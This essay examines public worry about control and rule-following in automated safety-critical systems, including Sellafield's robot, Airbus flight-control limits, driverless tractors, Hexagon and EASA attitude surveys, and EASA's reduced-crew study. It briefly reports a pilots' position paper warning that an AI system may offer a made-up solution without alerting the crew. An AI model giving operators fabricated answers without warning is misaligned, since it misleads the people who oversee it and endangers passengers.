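# Public concern about control and rule-following in automated safety-critical systems

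## What automated systems decide in nuclear plants, aircraft, factories and farms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Examples include nuclear reactors, airliners, industrial robots and heavy farm machines. In all four, software now makes some of the moment-to-moment decisions, meaning that no person chooses the action when it happens. The public mainly worries about losing control of such machines and being unable to rely on them to follow rules. How justified these fears are depends largely on what the software decides, which varies widely between systems.

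### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine carries out a task by a procedure that people fixed in advance. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) gives the example of anti-lock brakes. A sensor measures only a wheel's speed, and the reading triggers the next step in a cycle that engineers set, so the brakes work without a model of the road.

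An autonomous machine chooses its own actions without a person deciding each one. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that patrols for fires. The drone's patrol is automated, because it follows a list of map coordinates that a person supplied. Its firefighting is autonomous, because it finds a fire with a thermal camera and a depth camera, flies to it and releases a suppressant without human intervention or advance knowledge of the fire's location. Since one machine can combine both kinds of function, it usually makes more sense to assess the autonomy of each function than of the whole machine.

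Engineers have for decades graded how much a machine can do without a person. The scale that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels, and at the tenth the machine can work without human supervision. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described a simpler scale for unmanned vehicles in a talk that appears in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). Under direct control, an operator steers. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exemption, the system starts to act and the operator has an override, meaning the power to stop the machine or take over from it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is tired or looking elsewhere, the machine goes ahead under exemption but not under consent.

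Ito also held that there is "no such thing as pure autonomy", because every system is part of a larger one that includes people. That mostly holds for the machines now in use.

### Who decides what

Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England where most of the work is now clean-up, uses a four-legged robot called Spot to inspect places that are dangerous for people. According to Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*, the company tried the robot for three days in 2021, first sent it into a highly radioactive area in 2023/24, and drove it from outside the site boundary in 2025. It now plans to use the robot routinely. Spot balances itself on stairs and rough ground and can run a mission on its own. People choose what it inspects, usually steer it from a distance, and decide what to do about the readings. They control more of the work when it is delicate. *New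 robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a trial in which the robot carried swabbing equipment to take samples, and touch feedback helped the remote operator guide it.

Elsewhere in the nuclear industry, machines act with no person involved. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Glossary of terms* for its draft 2026 safety principles defines a protection system as one that monitors a facility and automatically starts preventive action when it senses an abnormal condition. This automation is simple, with a shutdown beginning when a reading crosses a limit, but it is far more consequential than anything Spot does.

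In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, explains the Airbus version, based mainly on the A330. In normal flight, the sidestick sets a load factor, the multiple of gravity that the aircraft undergoes, and the computers work out which surface movements will produce it. If the pilot leaves the stick in neutral, the aircraft holds 1g and flies level.

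The computers also keep the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down, and limit bank to 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the stick. They cap the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls if it grows too large. Within those limits, the pilots decide where the aircraft goes, how fast and how high, and whether the autopilot flies it there. On Boeing's 777, by contrast, the controls push back harder as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who keeps pushing can exceed it.

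In a factory, a robot arm that shares an unfenced bench with a worker usually decides much less. It repeats a series of positions that an engineer programmed. Sensors measure how near the worker is, or how hard the arm is pressing on something, and the controller slows or stops the arm when a reading passes a limit the engineer chose. The worker decides when to reach in, and normally when to restart the arm after a stop. The arm is dangerous mainly because it is strong and close to the worker. An arm that uses a camera to pick loose parts out of a bin is somewhat more autonomous, since it selects its own grip and path.

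The driverless tractor has the most autonomy of the four systems. AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) describes Deere's large 9RX pulling a field cultivator. The farmer maps the field, chooses how to till it, adjusts the tool and leaves. A Deere manager suggests that he could go home and sleep while the tractor works. It has sixteen cameras in place of a driver. According to John Deere, software takes about 100 milliseconds to sort the images and determine whether the ground ahead is safe to drive over. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a Deere technologist says that a neural network does the sorting. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by a programmer.

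When John Deere's autonomous tractor meets an obstacle, the farmer gets an alert on his phone, looks at the video, and can tell the tractor to drive round. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* reports that an earlier model stopped for any unknown object and sent its images to several human reviewers, who worked independently. If they all agreed it was a false alarm, they restarted the tractor in about 23 seconds without notifying the farmer. These accounts come largely from the manufacturer, so they are good evidence of how Deere intends to divide the work between people and machine, but not of how often the cameras miss something.

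### Why stopping is not always safe

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without causing harm. A tractor in a field is safe when it stands still. So is a robot arm, unless it has stopped with someone's hand underneath. Spot can stop too, but if it breaks down in a radioactive cell, someone has to fetch it. Other machines have to get somewhere before they are safe. In the cases that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, the fire drone flies home or lands when its battery runs low, and an underwater inspection robot returns to the surface when it develops a fault.

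An airliner at cruising height has no such safe place until it reaches a runway, so its designers try to make it lose functions a few at a time. Airbus (2023) states that all the limits keep working after any single system failure, but that certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. According to SKYbrary, some faults put the aircraft into "alternate law", in which automatic stall protection is lost and the pilots must recover from a stall themselves. Worse faults lead to "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the stick and no protections remain. The last level is a mechanical backup, which gives the crew just enough control to hold the aircraft level while they restart the computers.

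Each step down gives the pilots more to do when something has already failed. Lloyd's Register Foundation warned that operators make poor decisions when a machine unexpectedly returns control to them, unless they have been following the situation closely.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat. *Decay Heat* (1992), a U.S. Department of Energy training text for reactor staff, puts this heat at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts would therefore give off about 70 megawatts at first and 10 a day later. The heat stays significant for weeks or months, and if nothing carries it away, the fuel melts.

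The Office for Nuclear Regulation's definition of a "stable, safe state" requires much more than stopping the reactor. The reactor must be subcritical, which means that the chain reaction cannot sustain itself. Something must be removing enough heat, and any continuing release of radioactivity must be limited. The safety margins must also be steady or growing, or at least ample for whatever may still happen, with high confidence that this will last. A reactor needs cooling long after it is stopped, so the cooling equipment has to work too.

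Switching a machine off, which people often assume is always possible, is a decent safeguard for farm machinery. In a reactor it deals with only the first few seconds of an emergency, and it is no safeguard for an aircraft in flight.

### Two worries that people run together

When people call a machine "out of control", they may be asking whether a person can stop or correct it (control), or whether it will follow its rules when nobody is watching and whether those rules are right (rule-following).

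The Airbus limit on angle of attack shows that a system can follow a rule reliably and still fail to give people control. In normal flight, the limit holds even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. It applies every time and to every pilot, which is about as good as rule-following gets in engineering. But it fails on control, at least in the narrow sense that a pilot with a good reason to exceed the limit could not do so.

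The US aviation regulator, the FAA, issued a safety directive for two models of the A320neo after analysis and laboratory tests showed that the same protection worked less well in certain configurations. The nose might pitch too far when the crew commanded particular manoeuvres. The pilots had enough authority in this case, but the limit on their commands was unreliable. This is a different problem from a reliable limit that stops a pilot who needs to exceed it, and fixing one would not fix the other.

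A system that follows its rules reliably may still have the wrong rules. "Stop for anything you do not recognise" is a sensible rule for a tractor, but an aircraft that followed it would crash. People also sometimes disagree about what the rule should be. Ito, in a talk included in the National Academy of Engineering volume, mentions a 2017 German commission which concluded that a self-driving car should not use age to decide whom an accident injures. People in a web poll, however, leaned towards saving children over adults, so a car that followed either principle perfectly could still seem wrong to many people.

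A driverless tractor's rule-following matters more when the farmer is far away. A farmer who is asleep can't use the remote override, and the override may not work at all where there is no signal. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor rural connectivity among the obstacles to these machines. While the connection is down, the tractor's own rules are the only protection for anyone who walks into the field.

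### Five answers

Five main proposals address these worries. Most real systems combine them, but their supporters disagree about whether a human override makes a machine safer, what a machine should do when following its rules would cause harm, and whether anyone can responsibly approve a system that learned its behaviour from data.

One proposal is to keep a person in command, as California does on its farms. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* cites the state safety agency's view that the rule requiring an operator at the controls also covers self-driving tractors. The Mendocino Voice reports that the board has refused two petitions to change the rule. People who support keeping a person in command often also worry about deskilling, which is when people lose a skill because a machine does the work and they no longer practise it.

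Airbus and specialists in functional safety both favor confining the machine with engineered limits. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective function, such as an emergency stop, working when needed.

Some computer scientists want proof that the machine follows its rules, among them Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester, who worked with Abeywickrama and colleagues. They use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of a system, or its program, has a stated property. In one example from their workshop report, a robot inspects a radioactive room under ordinary control software, while a separate program, called a runtime monitor, checks its behaviour against safety properties and corrects any violation. The monitor is the part that the engineers formally verify.

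Researchers in machine ethics propose building ethical reasoning into machines. Their best-known example is the ethical governor, a component that checks a robot's proposed actions against ethical rules and blocks or replaces those that break them. In 2016, Lloyd's Register Foundation similarly called for ethical guidelines that designers would code into the machine.

Regulators and lawyers tend to prefer rules that bind the people who build and run an automated system. Their main tool is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. If the argument is wrong, a person or company is accountable.

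## What people fear about these systems, and what changes their minds

In October and November 2025, the polling firm Vitreous World asked 9,000 adults and 9,000 children aged 8 to 18 how they felt about robots. Hexagon, which sells measurement and positioning technology to factories and mines, commissioned the survey. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports the main results for adults, which suggest that many people are uneasy about robots and worry more about hacking than about breakdowns or job losses.

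### Worry about robots in nine countries

In the UK, 52% of adults surveyed said that "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" described how they felt when thinking about robots. The figure was 45% in the US and Brazil, 44% in Germany and China, 42% in India, 39% in Switzerland, 35% in Japan and 29% in South Korea.

The question is loose, since "something might go wrong" could mean that a robot drops a box or that it crushes someone's hand. Hexagon also defined a robot as any machine that carries out tasks on its own or with human guidance, whether it follows a program or acts independently, so the answers cover both automation and autonomy. In addition, 56% of British adults and 76% of Chinese adults said they considered AI chatbots to be robots. British and Chinese respondents may well have been worrying about different machines, which makes the ranking of countries less informative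 than it looks.

Worry also doesn't always mean opposition. Worry is fairly high in China, but 81% of adults there are excited about what robots could do. Across all nine countries, 40% of adults said a robot colleague would be exciting and 38% said it would be frightening, according to Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), a second set of results from the same survey.

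Asked what worried them most about robots at work, 51% of adults chose hacking or misuse, 41% chose malfunction or physical harm, and 41% chose job losses. The shares total well over 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. Hexagon concludes that security is the public's biggest concern and that people worry less about machines "going rogue" than is commonly assumed.

The survey's answer options are too broad to fully support that conclusion. Hexagon's hacking option covers any hacking or misuse that puts "data and systems at risk", so it would suit someone who fears that a robot will leak personal data as well as someone who fears that a stranger will take over a robot arm. Only the second person is worried about losing control of a dangerous machine, and we can't tell from the survey how many such people there are. The malfunction option also doesn't separate a robot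 that breaks down from one that works properly but doesn't follow its rules.

People seem to care about rules for robots. Hexagon reports that 86% of adults consider clear rules for what robots can and can't do essential, although only 21% named reliability as a concern. Perhaps they expect robots to follow whatever rules they have and mainly want someone to write good ones. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing that rules are essential, and their answers are weak evidence of which rules they would pay for or tolerate.

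Adults were also much happier for robots to do some jobs than others. Sixty-eight percent would prefer a robot to a human for lifting and moving heavy things, and 52% for monitoring hazards. Only 12% would choose a robot to care for children or for sick or elderly people, and only 14% would want robots in charge. A reactor's protection system falls somewhere between monitoring hazards and being in charge, since it watches for danger and then acts without human approval. Hexagon's published results don't cover that combination, and they give no separate figures for nuclear plants, aircraft or farms.

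### Why people mind factory robots less

Adults are most comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses (63%), followed by homes (46%), hospitals and clinics (45%), and classrooms (39%). British adults are warier, with 53% comfortable with robots in industrial settings, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK leads world in robot anxiety*.

Hexagon explains the preference by saying that factory tasks are well defined and that people understand the safety standards well. I doubt that most adults understand the standards, since they have little reason to know how close a robot arm may come to a worker before it has to slow down. A simpler explanation is that most people don't work in factories. Respondents who are comfortable with a factory robot are often comfortable with a risk to somebody else, whereas a robot at home would be near them and their children.

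These explanations lead to different predictions about farm machinery. If concern depends on how well defined the task is, people should be fairly relaxed about a driverless tractor, which does one job in a mapped field. If it depends on distance from the machine, people who walk through that field should be much less relaxed than people who live in a city. Comparing factory workers with everyone else would help show which explanation is right, because the workers know the machines best and stand nearest to them.

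Hexagon has a commercial interest in how these results are interpreted. Its chief technology officer, Burkhard Boeckem, says the data show that the path to adoption "runs through industry, not around it", and notes that Hexagon's technologies already operate there. An outside firm did the polling, and there is no particular reason to distrust the percentages. The company's explanations of them deserve more suspicion, especially the claim that seeing more robots makes people less afraid.

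### Does exposure make people more confident?

Hexagon says that anxiety about robots is closely correlated with exposure to them in everyday life. Its main example compares Britain and China. British adults are the least likely to have seen or used a robot (30%) and the most likely to be worried (52%). Among Chinese adults, 75% have seen or used one and 44% are worried.

The pattern looks weaker once Germany is included. Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* puts German exposure at 38%, about half the Chinese figure, yet Germans are exactly as worried as the Chinese. China is also more worried than India, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea. Three quarters of Chinese adults have encountered a robot, so if exposure mattered most, China ought to rank lower than joint fourth most worried of the nine countries.

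Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that exposure causes confidence. Confidence could instead lead to exposure, since companies can more easily put robots in shops and restaurants where customers already like them. Something else might also cause both. For example, a country with a shortage of workers might buy more robots, and its people might be more grateful for them. People in some countries may also be more willing than others to tell a pollster that they are worried.

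Comparing national averages can also hide what happens to individuals. Suppose that 60% of British adults who had met a robot were worried, compared with 49% of those who hadn't. Since 30% of British adults have met one, the national figure would be about 52%, as Hexagon reports. Now suppose that in China the figures for the same two groups were 46% and 38%, respectively. The national figure would be 44%, also as Hexagon reports. In this invented example, people who have met a robot are more worried in both countries, even though the country with more exposure has less worry overall.

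Because the same adults answered both questions, Hexagon could check this fairly easily by comparing those who had met robots with those who hadn't, one country at a time. This would still leave the problem that people who like robots seek them out. The proper test is an experiment, which Hexagon doesn't report, in which half of a group of people who have never worked near a robot are chosen at random to work near one for a few weeks, and everyone answers the same questions before and after.

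Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher quoted by Hexagon, says that fear often disappears when people meet a robot, "especially a small, friendly one". This is quite believable, but reactions to a small, friendly robot are a poor guide to how people will react to a large driverless tractor. The effect presumably also depends on how the robot behaves. A month beside a robot arm should reassure people only if it always stops in time.

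The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more careful about predicting the effects of exposure. In early 2021 it surveyed public attitudes to air taxis and delivery drones, which hardly anyone had seen in use. EASA says the online poll covered 4,000 citizens in six European cities. In its disclaimer to the results, EASA warned that opinion might change once people experienced these aircraft, but it didn't predict how.

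### What aviation professionals would accept

EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals, and the results show in much more detail what a workforce objects to. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports responses from 231 people to a questionnaire that was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024.

The respondents were volunteers. EASA sent the questionnaire to its own AI community and advertised it online, and it accepted only aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. About 81% were men, 78% were senior staff, 76% worked directly with AI systems and 17% worked for national aviation authorities. The direction of any bias is unclear, because members of an AI community are probably keener on AI than most pilots are, but people with a grievance are also more likely to fill in a questionnaire. The figures are best read as the opinions of 231 experienced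 people, some of whom may have changed their minds since the survey.

Each respondent rated eight imaginary scenarios from 1 to 7 for comfort (feeling relaxed about the situation), trust (believing that it was safe and reliable) and acceptance (being willing to approve it). Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. EASA (2025) announced the average of all three, 4.4, as the professionals' "acceptance of AI" and described it as cautious optimism.

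"Cautious" is right, but there isn't much optimism. Berlenga treats 3.5 as the midpoint of the scale, whereas the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. An average of 4.4 is therefore only slightly better than neutral. The scenarios also differ in what they ask people to accept, as Berlenga's averages for each one show:

| Scenario | Average of comfort, trust and acceptance |
|---|---|
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
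| AI shares air traffic control with a human colleague | 4.71 |
| AI assigns airline crew to flights | 4.56 |
| AI can start a go-around during landing | 4.46 |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| AI assists with aircraft maintenance | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a pilot's body to measure workload | 4.18 |
| Controllers take over when AI traffic control fails | 3.62 |

The terminal scenario, which Berlenga notes has no direct link to aviation safety, scored best. Most of the other gaps are too small to mean much, and the order of the middle four scenarios could easily be chance. Answers on accepting an automatic go-around, for example, vary so widely that even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way.

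The headline that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario can also mislead. The actual number was 171 out of 231, or 74%, but each person had eight chances to do so. Far fewer people rejected any one system. Among those who answered, 34% rejected the automatic go-around and 20% rejected sharing air traffic control with an AI.

#### The automatic go-around

In a go-around, the pilot abandons a landing, climbs away and usually tries again. The scenario describes an AI system, trained on earlier flights, that continuously estimates how likely it is that the landing will have to be abandoned. When the estimate approaches a threshold, the system sounds a warning and starts the go-around without waiting for the pilot's consent, though the pilot can override it.

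Fifty-nine percent of those who answered had at least a little trust that the system would be as safe as manual flying, but only 50% were inclined to accept it. The average for acceptance was 4.27, lower than for trust (4.50) or comfort (4.63). The difference is modest, and slightly different groups answered each question, but it suggests some professionals would turn down a system they thought was safe enough.

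EASA asked the people who rejected it what would change their minds and sorted their replies into 330 points. The most common, with 49 mentions, was ensuring human oversight. Another 35 points concerned accountability, and 18 concerned threats to aviation safety. In ten, respondents said that a landing involves more than the criteria for a go-around.

It is odd that so many respondents asked for human oversight of a system that the pilot could already override. Some may have missed the sentence about the override. I think it more likely that they wanted the pilot to make the decision in the first place, since a pilot close to the ground has little time to notice and reverse a machine's mistake. If so, an override won't necessarily satisfy people who want the system to get the pilot's consent before it acts. EASA could have tested this by giving half of the respondents a version in which the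 system proposes a go-around and waits for the pilot to agree.

#### Taking over from a machine after years of watching it

The lowest scores came from a scenario set in 2035. An AI system keeps aircraft apart over several European countries, and human controllers supervise it. The controllers train in a simulator every three months but have to intervene only about once a year, in minor events. Then a cyberattack disables the system during heavy daytime traffic, and the controllers have to take over.

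Of those who answered, 53% were uncomfortable with their ability to handle this, and 32% were comfortable. The average comfort score was 3.52. (Berlenga's summary gives it as 3.62, which is the average of all three scales.) Trust and acceptance were also below neutral, so this was the only scenario in which respondents leaned negative on every measure.

Respondents' negative answers were mostly about themselves. The questions covered how comfortable they were with their own skills, how much they trusted those skills without the AI, and whether they were ready to work without it, but not how good the AI was. EASA includes these answers in an overall score for AI, which mixes doubts about the AI with doubts about the people who back it up. The doubts about people are more interesting, because keeping a person in command works only if that person can still do the job.

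The people who gave low scores mostly asked for practice. Thirty of their points called for regular manual work and twenty for recurrent training. One wrote, "Skills should be used regularly in a live environment to keep them current." These people were imagining a job that many of them may not do, so we can't use their expectations about deskilling to estimate how fast controllers would lose their skills.

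Respondents were much happier with a scenario in which an AI controller works beside a human one, which 58% accepted and 20% didn't. The AI detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft and talks to the pilots, while the human coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. The AI does much the same work in both scenarios, but in this one the human works throughout and nothing has failed. That fits the idea that professionals dislike being a backup more than they dislike the machine. It's only a hint, though, because one set of questions was about the AI and the other was about the respondents' own abilities.

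#### Distrust of the people behind the machine

The scenario that drew the most comment involved an AI that monitors a pilot's physiological data to assess workload. It accounted for 580 of the 2,395 points EASA collected from people who rejected something. Its average trust rating was 3.86, just below neutral, although 52% of respondents leaned towards accepting it.

Respondents feared that the system would invade their privacy or threaten their careers, and many of their objections had little to do with whether it would work. Asked what would make the idea acceptable, one replied, "Nothing. Would quit job." Another predicted that pilots would end the scheme as soon as they learned that their employer could use the data against them.

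These people object because their employer writes the machine's rules and keeps the data. They could be entirely confident that the machine will follow those rules and still object, so better engineering wouldn't address their concern. A legal limit on what the employer may do with the data seems more promising.

When EASA asked the professionals how responsibility should be divided in the shared air traffic control scenario, they put the largest share (34%) on the organisation that deploys the AI and the smallest (13%) on the person using it. For accountability, the shares were 39% and 6%. The professionals have an obvious interest in this answer, but it is not unreasonable, because the organisation chooses the system and the user often can't refuse it.

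### Would passengers agree?

EASA wants to compare these answers with those of the public, but its public survey has no results yet. ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Έρευνα της EASA για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πτήσεις* (2026), a report in a Greek aviation magazine, says that the agency launched the passenger survey on 3 December 2026 and will keep it open until 31 January 2027. The survey asks people to imagine a flight involving AI and to say how comfortable they would be, how much they would trust the technology and whether they would accept it.

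The comparison may be rough. According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, a Romanian article about the plans, EASA intended to use five scenarios: drones that land themselves, traffic management before flights, predictive maintenance, aircraft that taxi themselves between runway and terminal, and airport planning. Maintenance and airport planning overlap with the scenarios the professionals saw. The list omits the automatic go-around and the failure of AI traffic control, the two scenarios that bear most directly on losing control in the air.

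The plans included a useful question about whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. Passengers who insist on this even for gate allocation probably want human control on principle, while those who insist on it only for moving aircraft are probably thinking about the danger.

### What else might change people's minds

Surveys can show what people say would reassure them, but neither Hexagon nor EASA ran an experiment to test whether it actually would.

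EASA asked whether people wanted regulation in six of the eight scenarios, and the share who did ranged from 80% for terminal allocation to 93% for monitoring pilots' bodies. Most wanted EASA to be in charge. However, EASA was asking the questions, and the alternative it offered was no regulation of the ethical issues at all. Even so, these are large majorities, and they agree with Hexagon's survey, in which 86% of adults wanted clear rules for robots.

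But regulation won't necessarily reassure the people who want it. One of the professionals trusted managers and regulators even less than the AI, and expected both to give in to pressure to cut costs. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same machine to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one that an independent regulator had approved it, and compare their answers. A third group, told that the manufacturer had approved it, would help show whether people are responding to the regulator's independence or merely to the word "approved".

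The evidence on explanation is more limited. Ten of the points against the automatic go-around were requests for deep knowledge of how the AI works, and EASA concluded that professionals expect the industry to make its systems transparent and explainable. But the respondents already knew more than most people. They rated their own understanding of AI in aviation at 3.52 out of 5, which Berlenga describes as good, and were still close to neutral about the scenarios. There was no less-informed group to compare them with, so it is unclear whether knowing more made them less hostile or made them more aware of how the systems can fail.

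How a pollster describes a machine may matter as much as any of this. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist quoted by Hexagon, says that most people reject the idea of being cared for by a robot but welcome technology that helps them stay independent at home, although the technology may be the same. If he is right, a change in a survey's wording could look like a change in public opinion. For example, people might approve of a driverless tractor when a poll asks about keeping farm workers away from dangerous jobs, but object to the same tractor when it asks about heavy machines with nobody at the wheel.

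An accident might change opinion more than any of these, but a one-time survey can't measure that. Researchers would need to ask similar people the same questions before and after an accident, and ideally keep asking long enough to see whether the effect fades. EASA's passenger survey could provide the baseline for aviation if the agency repeats it.

It also isn't obvious that regulators and manufacturers should try to make people more confident. Jim Everett, a moral psychologist quoted by Hexagon, thinks the aim should be "appropriate trust", in which people understand when a system is useful and when to be careful with it. By that standard, some of the worry in these surveys may be appropriate. Professionals who doubt they could take control of crowded airspace after years of watching a machine do the work may be right, and persuading them otherwise would not make the airspace safer.

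## The case for keeping a person in command

When EASA asked aviation professionals what would make an automatic go-around acceptable, they mentioned human oversight most often. Pilots' associations go further and want a qualified pilot in command throughout every airline flight, with a second qualified pilot alongside.

The best argument for keeping a person in command is that people can respond to situations nobody planned for. Engineers can only write procedures for situations they have thought of, but a pilot can notice that something looks wrong before any alarm sounds and try something that isn't in the manual. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, adds that an AI system may stop responding when conditions go beyond its design limits, or may offer a made-up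 solution without warning the crew.

People make mistakes too, so airliners carry two pilots. One flies while the other watches the instruments, checks decisions and takes over if the first falls ill. Two pilots checking each other are the last line of defence, according to *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the world's largest pilots' union.

A pilot on board also has to answer for the outcome and, unlike a software supplier or an operator on the ground, shares the passengers' risk. This is probably the weakest of the arguments, because pilots rarely make mistakes through not caring whether they survive. But it may help explain why people find a human pilot reassuring even when they know the autopilot does most of the flying.

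The dispute over whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots has tested these arguments more thoroughly than most debates about human control.

### What the manufacturers proposed

European rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial jet and any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the agency's plan for changing those rules. Manufacturers approached EASA about two ways of using fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots handle take-off and landing, but one flies alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, there is only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight.

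Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under EASA's guidance on "controlled rest", one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking the controls. An eMCO shift would be much longer. It lasted 150 minutes in the simulator trials for EASA, including time for the resting pilot to wake up and hear what had happened.

Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already handle most tasks in cruise, and that new equipment can help a lone pilot with the rest. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists the aims that Airbus set out in a 2022 presentation. The aircraft should cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce workload, help with system failures, make errors less likely and allow the pilot to go to the lavatory safely.

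According to Dave Semanchik, an ALPA lawyer whom Francis quotes, Airbus has also presented eMCO as a way to reduce fatigue. ALPA responds that countries with tired pilots should have better rest rules, not fewer pilots. A pilot who can lie down for two hours might well be fresher for the landing, but researchers working for EASA couldn't establish whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested overall.

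eMCO is also meant to save money by reducing the number of pilots a long-haul flight needs. However, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and found no sign that regulators planned to. Airlines would have to pay for new procedures and training, and the extra automation would also cost money.

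### The study for EASA

EASA commissioned the research to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, led the work from late 2022, and the final reports came out in June 2025. The detailed findings are the researchers' own and don't bind the agency.

The researchers first described how two pilots handle more than twenty situations, such as an engine failure, a sick passenger or a storm ahead, and then asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier literature, interviews with industry and a large survey of pilots. They also ran two experiments, one in an A320 simulator on fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and one in an A350 simulator on normal flight and failures.

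According to Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), pilots' associations, airlines, Airbus, Embraer and Dassault joined the project's consultation group. EASA decided to keep the project out of public events because the subject was very sensitive.

The most obvious danger is that the lone pilot becomes incapacitated. When there are two pilots, the other one usually notices. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, this took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a second pilot. An eye tracker can detect drooping eyelids, but a colleague can also notice sweating or an illogical command, and can ask what is wrong. Software that looks for odd inputs isn't much use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot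 every 15 minutes, but a second pilot would usually notice a problem much sooner, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Pilots surveyed reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see it once or twice a year. This seems alarmingly high, but the survey didn't define "subtle incapacitation", and Rutten and colleagues assume that the answers include excessive tiredness. The figure also leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

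Fatigue alone is dangerous. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo shift, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower and said they were bored throughout. More automation could make fatigue worse for bored pilots, though it helps those who have too much to do.

The natural remedy in an emergency is to wake the other pilot. But people are groggy after waking, and earlier research suggests that this state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure therefore barred the resting pilot from acting or joining in decisions for the first 15 minutes after waking. Most of the pilots in one experiment had difficulty following this rule, and they thought it especially unrealistic when the resting pilot was the captain.

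One result favoured eMCO. Crews who had just cut short a solo shift handled an engine fire just as well as crews who had been flying together. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The crews also said they found it difficult to work as a team again. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be a much harsher test. At 35,000 feet people typically remain able to act for 15 to 30 seconds, so a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

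A lone pilot also has no one to cross-check decisions. In the A350 simulator, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The crew caught it only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. One case can't establish how common such errors would be, but it illustrates how a second pilot can help catch them.

Rutten and colleagues thought that aircraft systems could take over some of the predictable checks, but not all with current technology. False satellite signals, for example, can make an aircraft display the wrong position without setting off an alert. Whether anyone notices depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. Pilots' associations have this kind of surprise in mind when they argue for keeping a person in command, although a bored pilot could easily miss it too.

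The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in during the solo shift, and healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between toilet visits. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand control to someone who had just woken up.

### What "not demonstrated" means

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for eMCO. The researchers didn't find that eMCO is unsafe or estimate how many accidents it would cause, and a good design might still demonstrate equivalent safety. Manufacturers told them that the new aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, but gave no details of these systems or of those that would support briefings between pilots, so the researchers couldn't judge how effective any of them would be.

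Equivalence is also a demanding standard, because eMCO could be slightly more dangerous than flying with two pilots and still be very safe by any ordinary measure. It is hard to prove, too, when accidents are so rare. To be 95% confident that a new way of flying causes fewer than one fatal accident per million flights, a regulator would need to see about three million flights without a fatal accident. No simulator experiment can come close to that number, so it makes more sense to ask what the second pilot does and whether anything else can do it as well.

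By that test, eMCO looked worse in some respects, not just unproven. With the technology they could examine, the researchers expected crews to detect incapacitation later than they do now, and they knew of no adequate substitute for the lost cross-check. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard, since passengers would bear much of the risk and had no part in the decision.

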